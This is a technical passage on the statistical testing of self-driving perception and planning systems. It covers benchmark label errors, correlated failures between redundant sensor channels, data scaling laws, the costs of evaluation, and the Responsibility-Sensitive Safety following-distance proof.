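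These gaps have a large effect on test scores. On KITTI, RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, had an average precision of 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Average precision reflects both missed objects and false alarms. Grounding DINO, which detects whatever objects a user names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable overall, but these two detectors swapped places on KITTI.

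Lidar labels can also be wrong because objects move during a scan. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and a rotating one typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings. A car at motorway speed moves three metres in that time, but its label gives one position at one instant. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, estimated the true positions from the objects' motion and found labels up to 2.5 metres off, with nearby objects affected as much as distant ones. They examined only ten sequences from each of three datasets, and they chose the sequences from one dataset, Argoverse 2, for their fast traffic. When they randomly shifted the Argoverse 2 labels by amounts similar to the errors they had found, a leading detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a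 drop about twice as large as its 2.3-point lead over the previous best method.

### Why label errors set a floor

Suppose a test asks whether a pedestrian is present, the detector is wrong with probability $e$, and the label is wrong with probability $\eta$. The test records an error when exactly one of them is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the measured error is

$$e(1-\eta)+\eta(1-e) = e+\eta-2e\eta.$$

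If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector has a measured error of 1%. A detector with a true error of 0.1% has a measured error of 1.10%, and one with a true error of 0.01% has a measured error of 1.01%. Developers could subtract the label error, but only if they knew it to within a small fraction of the detector's own error. Measuring an error rate of one in a million would require labels checked to an even higher standard.

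It was optimistic to assume that the detector's errors are independent of the label errors. A detector learns from labels that people made under the same instructions as the test labels, so it may learn to overlook what the labellers overlook. Its measured error can then fall below the label error while its true error does not. A detector that missed exactly the 11.1% of objects missing from the Cityscapes labels, and made no other mistakes, would get a perfect score. The study by Northcutt and colleagues provides evidence of a milder form of this effect. On mislabelled images, larger models agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse once people had corrected the labels.

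Having people check every case in which the detector and the label disagree works well for false alarms, where a quick look may show that the pedestrian was there. It is less reliable for objects that both the label and the detector missed. In their 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues found that automatic methods left up to 66% of the label errors undetected. Their later study suggests that on Cityscapes, reviewing every detection without a matching label, however low the detector's confidence, would uncover 99.6% of the errors, but people would have to look at about 67 boxes for each error found. Ranking the boxes by confidence and reviewing only the top ones avoids most of this work but finds only 44% of the errors.

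### Missing conditions and reused tests

Even with perfect labels, a test set provides no evidence about conditions that do not appear in it. The 7,481 KITTI images with public labels contain 4,487 labelled pedestrians. If a detector found all of these pedestrians, and they were all independent, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to 0.07%. That limit would apply only to pedestrians on streets like those in KITTI, so the detector's miss rate in snow would remain unknown.

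Developers commonly shuffle a dataset and set part of it aside for testing. *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (Abrecht et al., 2021) argued that such a random split is not enough to test perception. If developers shuffle individual frames, nearly identical neighbouring frames end up in both the training and test sets, and a detector that has memorised a street will do well on it again. They can prevent this by assigning whole drives or cities to one set. But both sets still come from the same collection, so a condition missing from the training data is probably missing from the test data too, and the score does not reveal the gap. If engineers deliberately add extra examples of rare conditions, the plain average no longer estimates the failure rate in ordinary driving.

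A test set also loses value as people reuse it. Suppose developers try 1,000 models on the same 10,000 images, and every model has a true error rate of 1%. Chance makes the measured rates vary by about 0.1 percentage points, so if the scores varied independently, the best would be near 0.7%. The winner would look almost a third better than the rest without being any better. (Real models share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.)

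If the developers choose all 1,000 models in advance, they can correct for this kind of reuse in the same way as for 100 driving conditions, which raises the required number of failure-free tests only from $3/p$ to about $9.9/p$. The correction no longer works once they look at the failures, repair the model and test it again on the same images. With enough rounds, almost any model can reach zero errors on a fixed test set. That result confirms that the developers repaired the known failures, but the rule of three does not apply to it. To estimate the repaired model's failure rate, they need images that they did not use for the repairs.

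### Testing two channels separately

The sample size might shrink dramatically if engineers could test parts of the perception system separately. Suppose a car has two channels, each a complete path from sensor to detected object, for instance a camera with its own network and a lidar with another. The car brakes if either channel detects a pedestrian. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in

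$$10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 100 \text{ million}$$

cases. Demonstrating that rate directly takes about 300 million cases, but 30,000 are enough to show that one channel fails less than once in 10,000. (For 95% confidence in both results together, each channel needs about 37,000.)

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* considers a target of one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours. Testing this directly would require recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year. If the sensing subsystems are approximately independent, on the order of 100,000 examples would be enough to test each one.

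A car that brakes whenever either channel reports something also brakes for the false alarms of both. A majority vote among three channels reduces both misses and false alarms, because the result is wrong only when at least two channels are wrong. If the channels are independent and each fails once in 10,000 cases, this happens about three times in 100 million cases.

Many systems merge camera, lidar and radar data before detecting anything, so having several sensors does not by itself create separate channels. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* points out that such sensors may overlap without being independent. If mud covers the front camera, a network designed to use all three sensors may not work with only the other two.

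### A correlation of 0.01

Let $p$ be the failure rate of each channel and $\rho$ the correlation, this time between the failures of the two channels on the same case. Gottschalk and colleagues gave the joint failure rate as approximately

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho p + p^2.$$

For $p = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the probability that both channels fail together is about one in a million, a hundred times the rate for independent channels. Even this small correlation means that when one channel fails, the other fails about 1% of the time instead of 0.01%. A single shared cause, such as thick spray from a lorry, would produce it by causing a hundredth of each channel's failures.

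If the target remains one joint failure in 100 million cases, each channel must be correspondingly better, and the test correspondingly longer:

| Correlation between failures | Joint rate if each channel fails once in 10,000 | Failure-free cases per channel to meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2 in 100 million | 49,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
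| 0.25 | 25 in a million | 75 million |
| 0.58 | 58 in a million | 174 million |

The last column assumes that the engineers already know the correlation and that it stays the same as the channels improve. Gottschalk and colleagues showed that estimating the correlation is as hard as the original problem. An estimate from $N$ cases is uncertain by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so confirming that $\rho$ is no larger than 0.0001 would take about 270 million cases, close to the 300 million of the direct test. So many are needed because independent channels fail together only once in 100 million cases, and checking that rate takes several hundred million.

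The same paper calculates how many labelled frames a whole test programme needs. In its most favourable scenario for German roads, with the car required to be ten times safer than human drivers, a direct test of perception needs 1.5 trillion. Two independent channels reduce this to 52 million, but if the channels have a correlation of 0.01, the number is 37 billion.

### How independent neural networks are

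Gottschalk and colleagues then measured how strongly errors were correlated between small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. Pairs trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Changing the network's design or its random starting values made almost no difference. Training each network in a pair on a separate half of the data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, which is still far too high to allow a shorter test.

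They also penalized the networks during training for making the same mistakes. On the letters, a mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but largely by making the networks worse. Their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, whereas five independent networks with the same accuracies would all have been wrong on about 0.1%.

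These experiments are very different from driving. The individual networks in the digit test were wrong about a quarter of the time, and a camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit do. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how real driving sensors would compare. Wrong labels may also have inflated some of the correlations. Among the images on which the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, as one would expect if both networks were right and the label was wrong. Each wrong label makes two good channels appear to fail at once, so a low correlation between them is especially hard to measure.

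More recently, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared combinations of detection models and cameras in a driving simulator. They proposed measuring the share of objects that at least one detector gets right and the share that all of them get right. For example, if two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, the shares are two thirds and one third. The combined system's reliability must lie between these shares under any voting rule, because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed. This method doesn't require assuming that the detectors fail independently, but measuring very rare joint failures takes as many cases as a direct test.

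Some shared causes lie outside the neural networks. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that radar keeps measuring distances when sunlight blinds a camera, so redundancy works well against that fault. But frozen or delayed frames can corrupt sensor data before the car combines it. A calibration error, meaning a wrong record of where the sensors sit relative to one another, can shift the perceived positions of objects while every sensor appears to be working.

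A second channel is still worth having, because even with a correlation of 0.25, it would prevent about three quarters of the misses that a single channel makes. Engineers can also deliberately freeze frames or disturb the calibration to find faults that make both channels fail. They can then fix those faults, but these tests do not measure how often the remaining ones occur on the road.

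## What each further reduction in error costs in training and evaluation

A test measures an error rate but does nothing to lower it. To lower it, developers usually train on more data, and the returns diminish in a fairly regular way. For many kinds of model, the test error falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples $N$:

$$E(N) = \beta N^{-a}.$$

The constant $\beta$ depends on the task, and the exponent $a$ determines how fast the error falls as training data grows. Researchers estimate both by training the same kind of model on increasingly large portions of a dataset. They plot the errors on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, and call the result a learning curve or scaling law. Dividing the error by ten takes $10^{1/a}$ times as much training data, while the test set needs to grow only tenfold.

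| Exponent $a$ | Training data to halve the error | Training data to divide the error by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.188 | 40 times | 209,000 times |

Suppose a pedestrian detector has an error rate of 1% after training on a million images. The rule $n = 100/p$ requires 10,000 images to test it. To reach an error rate of 0.01%, the developers need a test set of a million images and, if $a$ is 0.5, a training set of 10 billion. If $a$ is 0.3, the training set grows to 4.6 trillion images, which one camera taking ten images a second would need almost 15,000 years to record.

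A training image usually costs much less than a test image, though, because training can tolerate some wrong labels and many near-duplicates, while a test of a very low error rate can tolerate neither. Nobody has measured a learning curve over a range like this, so the figures in the trillions show only how strongly the estimate depends on the exponent.

### Learning curves for driving

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA measured such a curve in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), for a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. They trained the network to reproduce what human drivers did, a method called imitation learning, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They tested it in places that did not appear in the training data. The error was the distance between the car's predicted position three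 seconds ahead and its actual position. Doubling the training data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres.

A pure power law did not fit these results well, so the team added a floor:

$$E(N) = \varepsilon_\infty + \beta N^{-a}.$$

The exponent came out at about 0.4, which looks encouraging, but it applies only to the part of the error above the floor $\varepsilon_\infty$. On the fitted curve, the floor is 54% of the error at 16 hours, and the network trained on 8,192 hours was already close to it. Naumann and colleagues estimated what further improvements would take:

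| Reduction in path error | Additional hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

A 7% reduction would take the error below the floor, so on this curve no amount of data could achieve it. The floor is specific to this network and this measure of error, and a crash rate need not have the same one. When the team replaced the image-processing part of the network with one about twice as large, the larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's result at 8,192. Part of the floor may come from the human drivers, since two good drivers can take slightly different paths through the same bend and no model can predict both.

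The curves were also optimistic. Using only the results up to 2,048 hours, the team predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach the error that actually took 8,192. For turns, the prediction was 2,789 hours. Extrapolation was more accurate in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), which fitted a scaling law to more than 200 training runs of models that generate driving videos and predicted the loss of a model eight times larger than any of them to within 3.6%. But that loss measures how well a model generates video, and the extrapolation was only eightfold, whereas dividing an error by ten requires at least 100 times as much training data.

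The exponent of 0.188 comes from *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a larger study by Chinese researchers and the car maker Li Auto. Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations, the largest set amounting to about 30,000 hours. Over this 400-fold increase in data, the path error on their fitted line fell by about two thirds. The largest run used 512 processors for 31 million training steps, against 64 processors and 600,000 steps for the smallest, so computing effort grew roughly in proportion to the data. If the line continued, a further tenfold reduction in error would take 6 billion hours of driving, which a fleet of 10,000 cars recording day and night would need about 70 years to collect.

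### Path error and crashes

These exponents all describe open-loop tests, in which the model plans a path for a recorded scene and a program compares the plan with what the human driver did. The plan never affects what happens next. Even if it would have taken the car off the road, the next frame still comes from the recording of the human's drive. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so its mistakes change the situations it has to handle next.

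Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different learning curves. Naumann and colleagues put their networks in control of a simulated car on two stretches of highway with little traffic. The average distance before the car left the road improved as the training data grew to 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. They attributed this partly to a known weakness of imitation learning, which is that human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so their driving provides few examples of how to get back. The simulated images also differed from real camera images, but varying the training images to reduce this difference did not remove the plateau.

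In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the closed-loop safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. They suggested that once a model follows human paths fairly closely, the small remaining differences rarely affect safety. They cautioned that their open-loop and closed-loop tests did not use matching scenes.

The best evidence that more training improves closed-loop driving comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes on 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models learned to predict how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers then adapted them to drive in simulation and counted the scenarios in which the models failed.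 The number of failures fell as training compute increased, again following a power law towards a floor.

Baniodeh and colleagues varied only the scale, and pointed out that many studies that found no link between open-loop and closed-loop results had compared models of different designs. Differences in design cannot explain the NVIDIA plateau, because Naumann and colleagues also kept the design fixed while they added data. A more likely reason is that Waymo's models received a list of positions and speeds instead of images, so the simulator's appearance could not affect their output. Waymo also enlarged the models along with the data.

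Waymo counted a scenario as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress along the route than the human driver had. The failure count is therefore not a crash rate. It could drop because the model lagged far behind the human driver less often, with no change in collisions.

Waymo's study also shows how quickly the computing bill can grow. For a given amount of computing $C$, the best model size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$. To make good use of ten times as much data, developers would need a model about 27 times larger and

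$$10^{1/0.44} \approx 190$$

times as much computing. The optimal models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, which is convenient because they must run inside a car. They also needed far more data, perhaps, the team suggested, because uncommon kinds of driving are so thinly spread through it.

Some studies measured collisions directly. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames and tested them on 100 difficult scenarios. One of their models had 59% fewer collisions with 70 million frames than with 70,000. A thousand times as much data therefore divided the collision rate by 2.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. Another comparison shows why path error is a poor substitute for crashes. With 70 million frames, a network with 7 billion adjustable numbers followed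 the human path slightly more closely than one with 50 million (1.22 metres of average error against 1.26), yet its collision rate was 14% higher. With only 100 test scenarios, some of these differences could be due to chance.

The training method may matter more than the amount of data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation model on increasing numbers of nine-second traffic scenes and let it drive in simulation. It collided and left the road less often as the number of scenes grew to about 20,000, after which the rates levelled off. A model trained in the simulator by trial and error (reinforcement learning) had much lower failure rates with at most 10,000 scenes.

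Jeon and colleagues also examined what the models had learned and found problems that a good average score did not reveal. They trained simple classifiers to read predictions about nearby vehicles from the models' internal values. With more data, the models became better at ignoring distant cars, but they still picked out the dangerous vehicle too late before near-collisions. When the researchers removed other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier, the models often drove worse, apparently because they had come to rely on those vehicles in ways unrelated to safety.

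### Bottou's argument about rare cases

In the study by Naumann and colleagues, 92% of the data showed a car keeping to its lane, so another hour of random driving consists mostly of things the model can already do. Bottou described the general problem in an earlier talk, using the example of search queries, roughly half of which are unique. A few queries are so common that a system has far more examples than it needs, while a great many are too rare for it to learn. Doubling such a dataset hardly changes the average accuracy, because the common queries dominate the average, but it gives the system enough examples to learn another batch of rare queries. Bottou concluded that adding data brings diminishing returns in average accuracy but not in the range of queries the system can learn.

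In a simplified model of driving, the $k$-th most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$, so the most common makes up 61% of driving, the second 15% and the third 7%. The system always fails in a situation until it has seen 100 examples of it, and never fails afterwards. With about 164 million random examples, it learns the 1,000 most common situations and has an average accuracy of 99.94%. Doubling the data raises the average accuracy only to 99.96%, but the system learns 414 more situations.

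This model also produces a learning curve. The number of situations learned grows as $\sqrt{N}$ and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to that number, so the error falls as $N^{-0.5}$. If the frequencies are proportional to $1/k^s$, the exponent is

$$a = 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

When rare situations make up more of driving, $s$ is closer to 1 and the average error falls more slowly. An exponent of 0.3 corresponds to an $s$ of about 1.4. Real systems do not learn this cleanly, and nobody has a list of driving situations from which to measure $s$, but the model is one explanation of why the exponents are so small.

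The system fails 100% of the time in every situation it has not yet learned, and some such situations remain however much data the developers add. More data therefore never produces a worst-case guarantee.

If developers rewarded coverage instead of average accuracy, as Bottou proposed, they could ignore most further examples of familiar cases and concentrate on examples at the limits of what the system has learned. This makes sense as it stands for search queries, but for driving, developers would also need to weight rare situations by how much harm a failure would do, since that varies greatly.

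### Getting more from each example

Many engineers think the exponents are discouraging because the data is collected at random. They expect to do much better by selecting rare cases, labelling automatically and adding synthetic data, and some of the measured gains are large.

To test the effect of selecting training examples directly, Zheng and colleagues added examples of two kinds of manoeuvre in which their model performed badly, while keeping the whole training set at 2 million demonstrations. For moving from a side road to the main road of a highway, the path error fell by about a quarter when the number of examples rose from 643 to 2,569. For one kind of lane change, an increase from 4,972 examples to 21,836 reduced the error by a third.

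If the 643 examples reflect how often the highway manoeuvre occurs, the researchers would have had to collect about 6 million random demonstrations to obtain the other 1,926. Selection would then have reduced the training data for this manoeuvre by a factor of about 3,000. As data was added, the error fell only slightly faster within the two manoeuvres (with exponents of roughly 0.2 and 0.27) than across the whole dataset (0.188), so most of the reduction in data came from leaving out unnecessary examples.

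A car still has to encounter the rare case before anyone can select it, which favours companies with many customer cars on the road. Selection also requires someone to have defined the manoeuvre and noticed that the model handles it badly. This matters less if models can combine what they have learned. Zheng and colleagues, again in an open-loop test, left two kinds of scenario out of training, including steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations of other scenarios, the model did worse on the missing two than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap had closed, presumably because the model had learned about high speeds and about obstacles separately.

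Labelling costs almost nothing in imitation learning, since the path the human driver took serves as the label. Li and colleagues obtained a second free label by also training their models to predict the next camera image. With 70 million frames, this reduced the collision rates of their two models by 20% and 16%. With 700,000 frames the effect was mixed, and one model collided more often than it did without the image prediction. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the other road users Waymo's cars observe also provide free examples. Ten miles of driving by observed vehicles were as useful as two to three miles by Waymo's own drivers.

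Synthetic data can multiply the examples of a scene. *SimScale* (2025) reconstructs recorded drives in three dimensions, simulates paths the human driver did not take, and renders what the cameras would have shown. This could supply the recovery manoeuvres that imitation learning lacks. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) starts with 384,000 scenes that SimScale produced from about 85,000 real ones and selects 50,000 or 100,000 of them for training, on the assumption that the rest add little. Because the synthetic scenes are reconstructions, any kind of weather or road user missing from the 85,000 originals will normally be missing from them too.

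The learning curve for random data therefore overestimates what a capable developer will spend on training. But none of these methods reduces the number of cases a statistical test needs, because that number depends on the error rate and not on how the developer achieved it.

### Tesla's 10 billion miles

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe driving without supervision needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". He was commenting on NVIDIA's plans for self-driving cars, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Tesla's supporters were arguing at the time that NVIDIA was far behind in real-world data, so a high data requirement suited his company.

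Tesla's customers soon reached 10 billion miles. According to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), cars using the company's supervised driving system were driving about 29 million miles a day by late April, double the rate at the start of the year. Carscoops put the total at 10.03 billion miles, including 3.7 billion in cities, and noted that Tesla had still not delivered an unsupervised system.

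The published learning curves show no sign of a threshold at 10 billion miles or anywhere else. At 29 million miles a day, the next 10 billion would take a little under a year. Doubling the data would reduce the error by 19% with an exponent of 0.3, and by 12% with an exponent of 0.188. Total mileage is also a poor measure of training data, for the reasons Bottou gave. Waymo's scaling study used 5.6 million miles, less than a thousandth of Tesla's total.

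The 10 billion miles are close to the 11 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a 20% improvement on the human death rate. But a human driver was supervising and could intervene, so these miles measure the safety of the car and the driver together.

### The bill for one test

The cost of evaluation is easiest to see in a specific case. Suppose developers want to show, at 95% confidence, that a perception system misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million encounters. They need 3 million independent encounters without a miss. The estimate below is in working hours and computer time, which a developer can multiply by local prices. It assumes that:

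- a test car averages 25 miles per hour and has one usable encounter per mile;
- each recording lasts ten seconds and comes from seven cameras with the resolution that Zheng and colleagues used, taking ten images a second, with compression to a hundredth of the original size;
- one person spends one minute labelling each encounter;
- a computer replays the recordings through the perception software at the speed of real driving.

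| | Fewer than 1 miss in 100,000 | Fewer than 1 miss in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Driving | 12,000 car-hours | 120,000 car-hours |
| Labelling | 5,000 person-hours | 50,000 person-hours |
| Storage | 52 terabytes | 520 terabytes |
| Replay, for each release | 830 computer-hours | 8,300 computer-hours |

A large company can afford this much driving and labelling. The driving would take 100 cars 50 days around the clock, and the labelling would take about 28 people a year. The most doubtful assumption is that each encounter takes one minute to label. If 11 people spent a minute each on every encounter, in line with the recent audit of KITTI and Cityscapes, labelling would take 550,000 hours, or about 300 people for a year. Automatic labelling would reduce the work, but a labelling program may miss the same pedestrians as the system it is supposed to check.

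A hundred computers could replay all the recordings in three and a half days, so developers can check every candidate release against them. Replay can test perception, such as whether the software detects a pedestrian, but it can't test the whole car, because a recorded pedestrian cannot react when the new software brakes later than the old software did. To test the whole car, developers need either reactive simulation, where other road users respond to the car, or new miles on the road.

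Developers also need new recordings once they have used the old ones to fix the system. Testing 12 candidate releases a year, each on new encounters, would take 1.4 million car-hours and, even at one minute per label, 600,000 hours of labelling each year. If heavy rain at night makes up one encounter in a thousand, showing the same miss rate in those conditions would take 3 billion miles of random collection for each release.

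## What worst-case proofs can guarantee about a driving system

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without testing any of them, so ruling out a rare failure takes no more work than ruling out a common one. Researchers have proved statements about the decisions a car makes in traffic and about the neural networks that process its sensor data. The proofs about driving decisions need little more than school physics, and the hard part is choosing the assumptions. The proofs about neural networks need a lot of computing and so far cover much smaller problems than detecting pedestrians from a moving car.

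### Mobileye's case against counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known set of provable driving rules, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They first argued that nobody could show a car to be safe by driving it, using the same kind of arithmetic as Kalra and Paddock but a much stricter target. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours, and they thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. That target is one fatal crash per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour.

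These figures need two corrections. One fatal crash per million hours would be one per 30 million miles, nearly three times the present US death rate, so the target is about 360 times better than human drivers. Demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles by the rule of three, not 30 billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also objected that developers can collect miles on empty roads, where no other driver challenges the car's decisions, and must start counting again after every change to the planning software.

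Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that a car would never cause a crash and could compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. The only way to avoid such situations is not to drive. The researchers took their aim from the legal duty of care and turned it into five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever this would not cause another one. They gave each rule a mathematical definition.

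### The safe following distance

The first rule requires enough distance to the car in front. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate of up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react and may even accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until it stops. The minimum safe distance is

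$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}},$$

or zero if this expression is negative.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (45 miles per hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

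| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | Distance the rear car covers at 20 m/s while it reacts | 10.0 |
| $\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2$ | Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.4 |
| $(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2/2a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | Rear car's braking distance from its new speed of 21.5 m/s | 57.8 |
| $-v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | Front car's braking distance, which also gives the rear car room | −25.0 |
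| $d_{\min}$ | Minimum safe distance | 43.2 |

The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. This is enough because once the front car is the slower of the two, it stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. If two cars approach each other in the same lane, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances instead of the difference. With the same response time and acceleration, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², it would be 136 metres.

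### Why keeping the distance prevents a rear-end crash

The formula covers a single braking manoeuvre, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the result to a whole journey by induction. They called a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$, and defined a "proper response" to it. During the response time the rear car may accelerate at no more than the assumed maximum. It must then brake at the assumed minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it may not start again. The proof follows the rear car through time:

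1. When the car first pulls away, the gap is safe, because the rule forbids starting otherwise.
2. As long as the gap stays safe, there is no collision. The gap would have to become dangerous before it could shrink to zero.
3. At the moment the gap becomes dangerous, it is still just large enough for the worst case in the formula. The car responds properly, so it does not hit the car in front before the gap is safe again or it has stopped.
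4. If it has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe. The situation is then the same as in step 1 or 2, and the argument repeats for as long as the journey lasts.

When many cars are nearby, the software can check each one separately and obey the strictest limit on acceleration. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. If they required it to accelerate whenever another car approached fast from behind, that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

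The proof also places no restrictions on the planner while the gap is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study in verifying and testing RSS, describes the rules as an envelope within which the car may use any acceleration or braking it is capable of. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses this to put a simple safeguard around a complicated planner. The planner drives by default. Whenever the RSS condition no longer holds, a monitor hands control to a second program that executes only the proper response. Engineers then do not have to prove anything about the planner, which may be a neural network.

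### How cautious the assumptions should be

The proof works for any parameter values, but the road may not match them. If the front car brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the argument breaks down at step 3. Engineers can prevent this by assuming harsher braking, at the cost of longer gaps. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* gives a simple conversion from gaps to traffic: if one neglects the length of the cars, the number that can pass per second is one divided by the time gap between them. Its model of ordinary driving uses a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 2,400 cars per lane per hour. For the example at 20 m/s, RSS gives:

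| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 35 m | 1.7 s | 2,070 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 m | 2.2 s | 1,670 |
| 4 | 10 | 48 m | 2.4 s | 1,500 |
| 4 | unlimited | 68 m | 3.4 s | 1,060 |
| 2 | unlimited | 126 m | 6.3 s | 570 |
| 1 (about what ice allows) | unlimited | 242 m | 12.1 s | 300 |

Assuming that the car ahead can brake without limit means treating it as if it were already standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conceded that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. Human drivers also take a risk because, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* points out, they do not expect the car ahead to brake as hard as a racing car. Harsher assumptions about sideways movement would stop traffic altogether, because no gap protects a car from a neighbour who may swerve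 at any moment.

Engineers often choose the parameter values to match accepted practice. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied RSS to drone recordings of German motorways and set the minimum braking rate at 6 m/s² to roughly match a German rule of thumb, which is to keep a distance in metres of half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h its parameters give 48 metres, while those of the worked example would give 73 metres. The mathematics provides no reason to prefer either. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalised the formula to allow any stated braking pattern for either car, in an attempt to keep the guarantee without reducing traffic flow.

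Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values. The engineering association IEEE (2022) has since published a standard, IEEE 2846, and amended it in 2025. For a number of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. "Reasonably foreseeable" excludes some things that are physically possible. In IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), the working group asks whether a car should allow for someone jumping into the road at any moment, which would make it almost impossible to drive past a pavement. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), describes how developers can choose and validate values for their own conditions. IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE notes that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

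Even values that regulators and industry agree on can be wrong for a particular stretch of road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examined what the RSS formula requires in practice, at a time when Mobileye was already using RSS in its test fleet. Applying the formula requires information about both cars' brakes, the slope and the road surface, all of which vary a great deal. A single set of values that is safe everywhere would make the car drive as if every road were icy. The paper therefore discusses dividing the operational design domain into small parts, each with its own values. The uncertainty then becomes the probability that the car has selected a part that matches the road it is on.

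### Bounds on a small neural network

RSS assumes that the car knows where the other vehicles are. Perception has to supply that information, and a proof about perception has to deal with a neural network. Most of the networks that researchers verify compute weighted sums and then apply a function called a ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

In a hypothetical network with one input $x$ and two ReLUs,

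$$h_1=\max(0,\,x+2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2.$$
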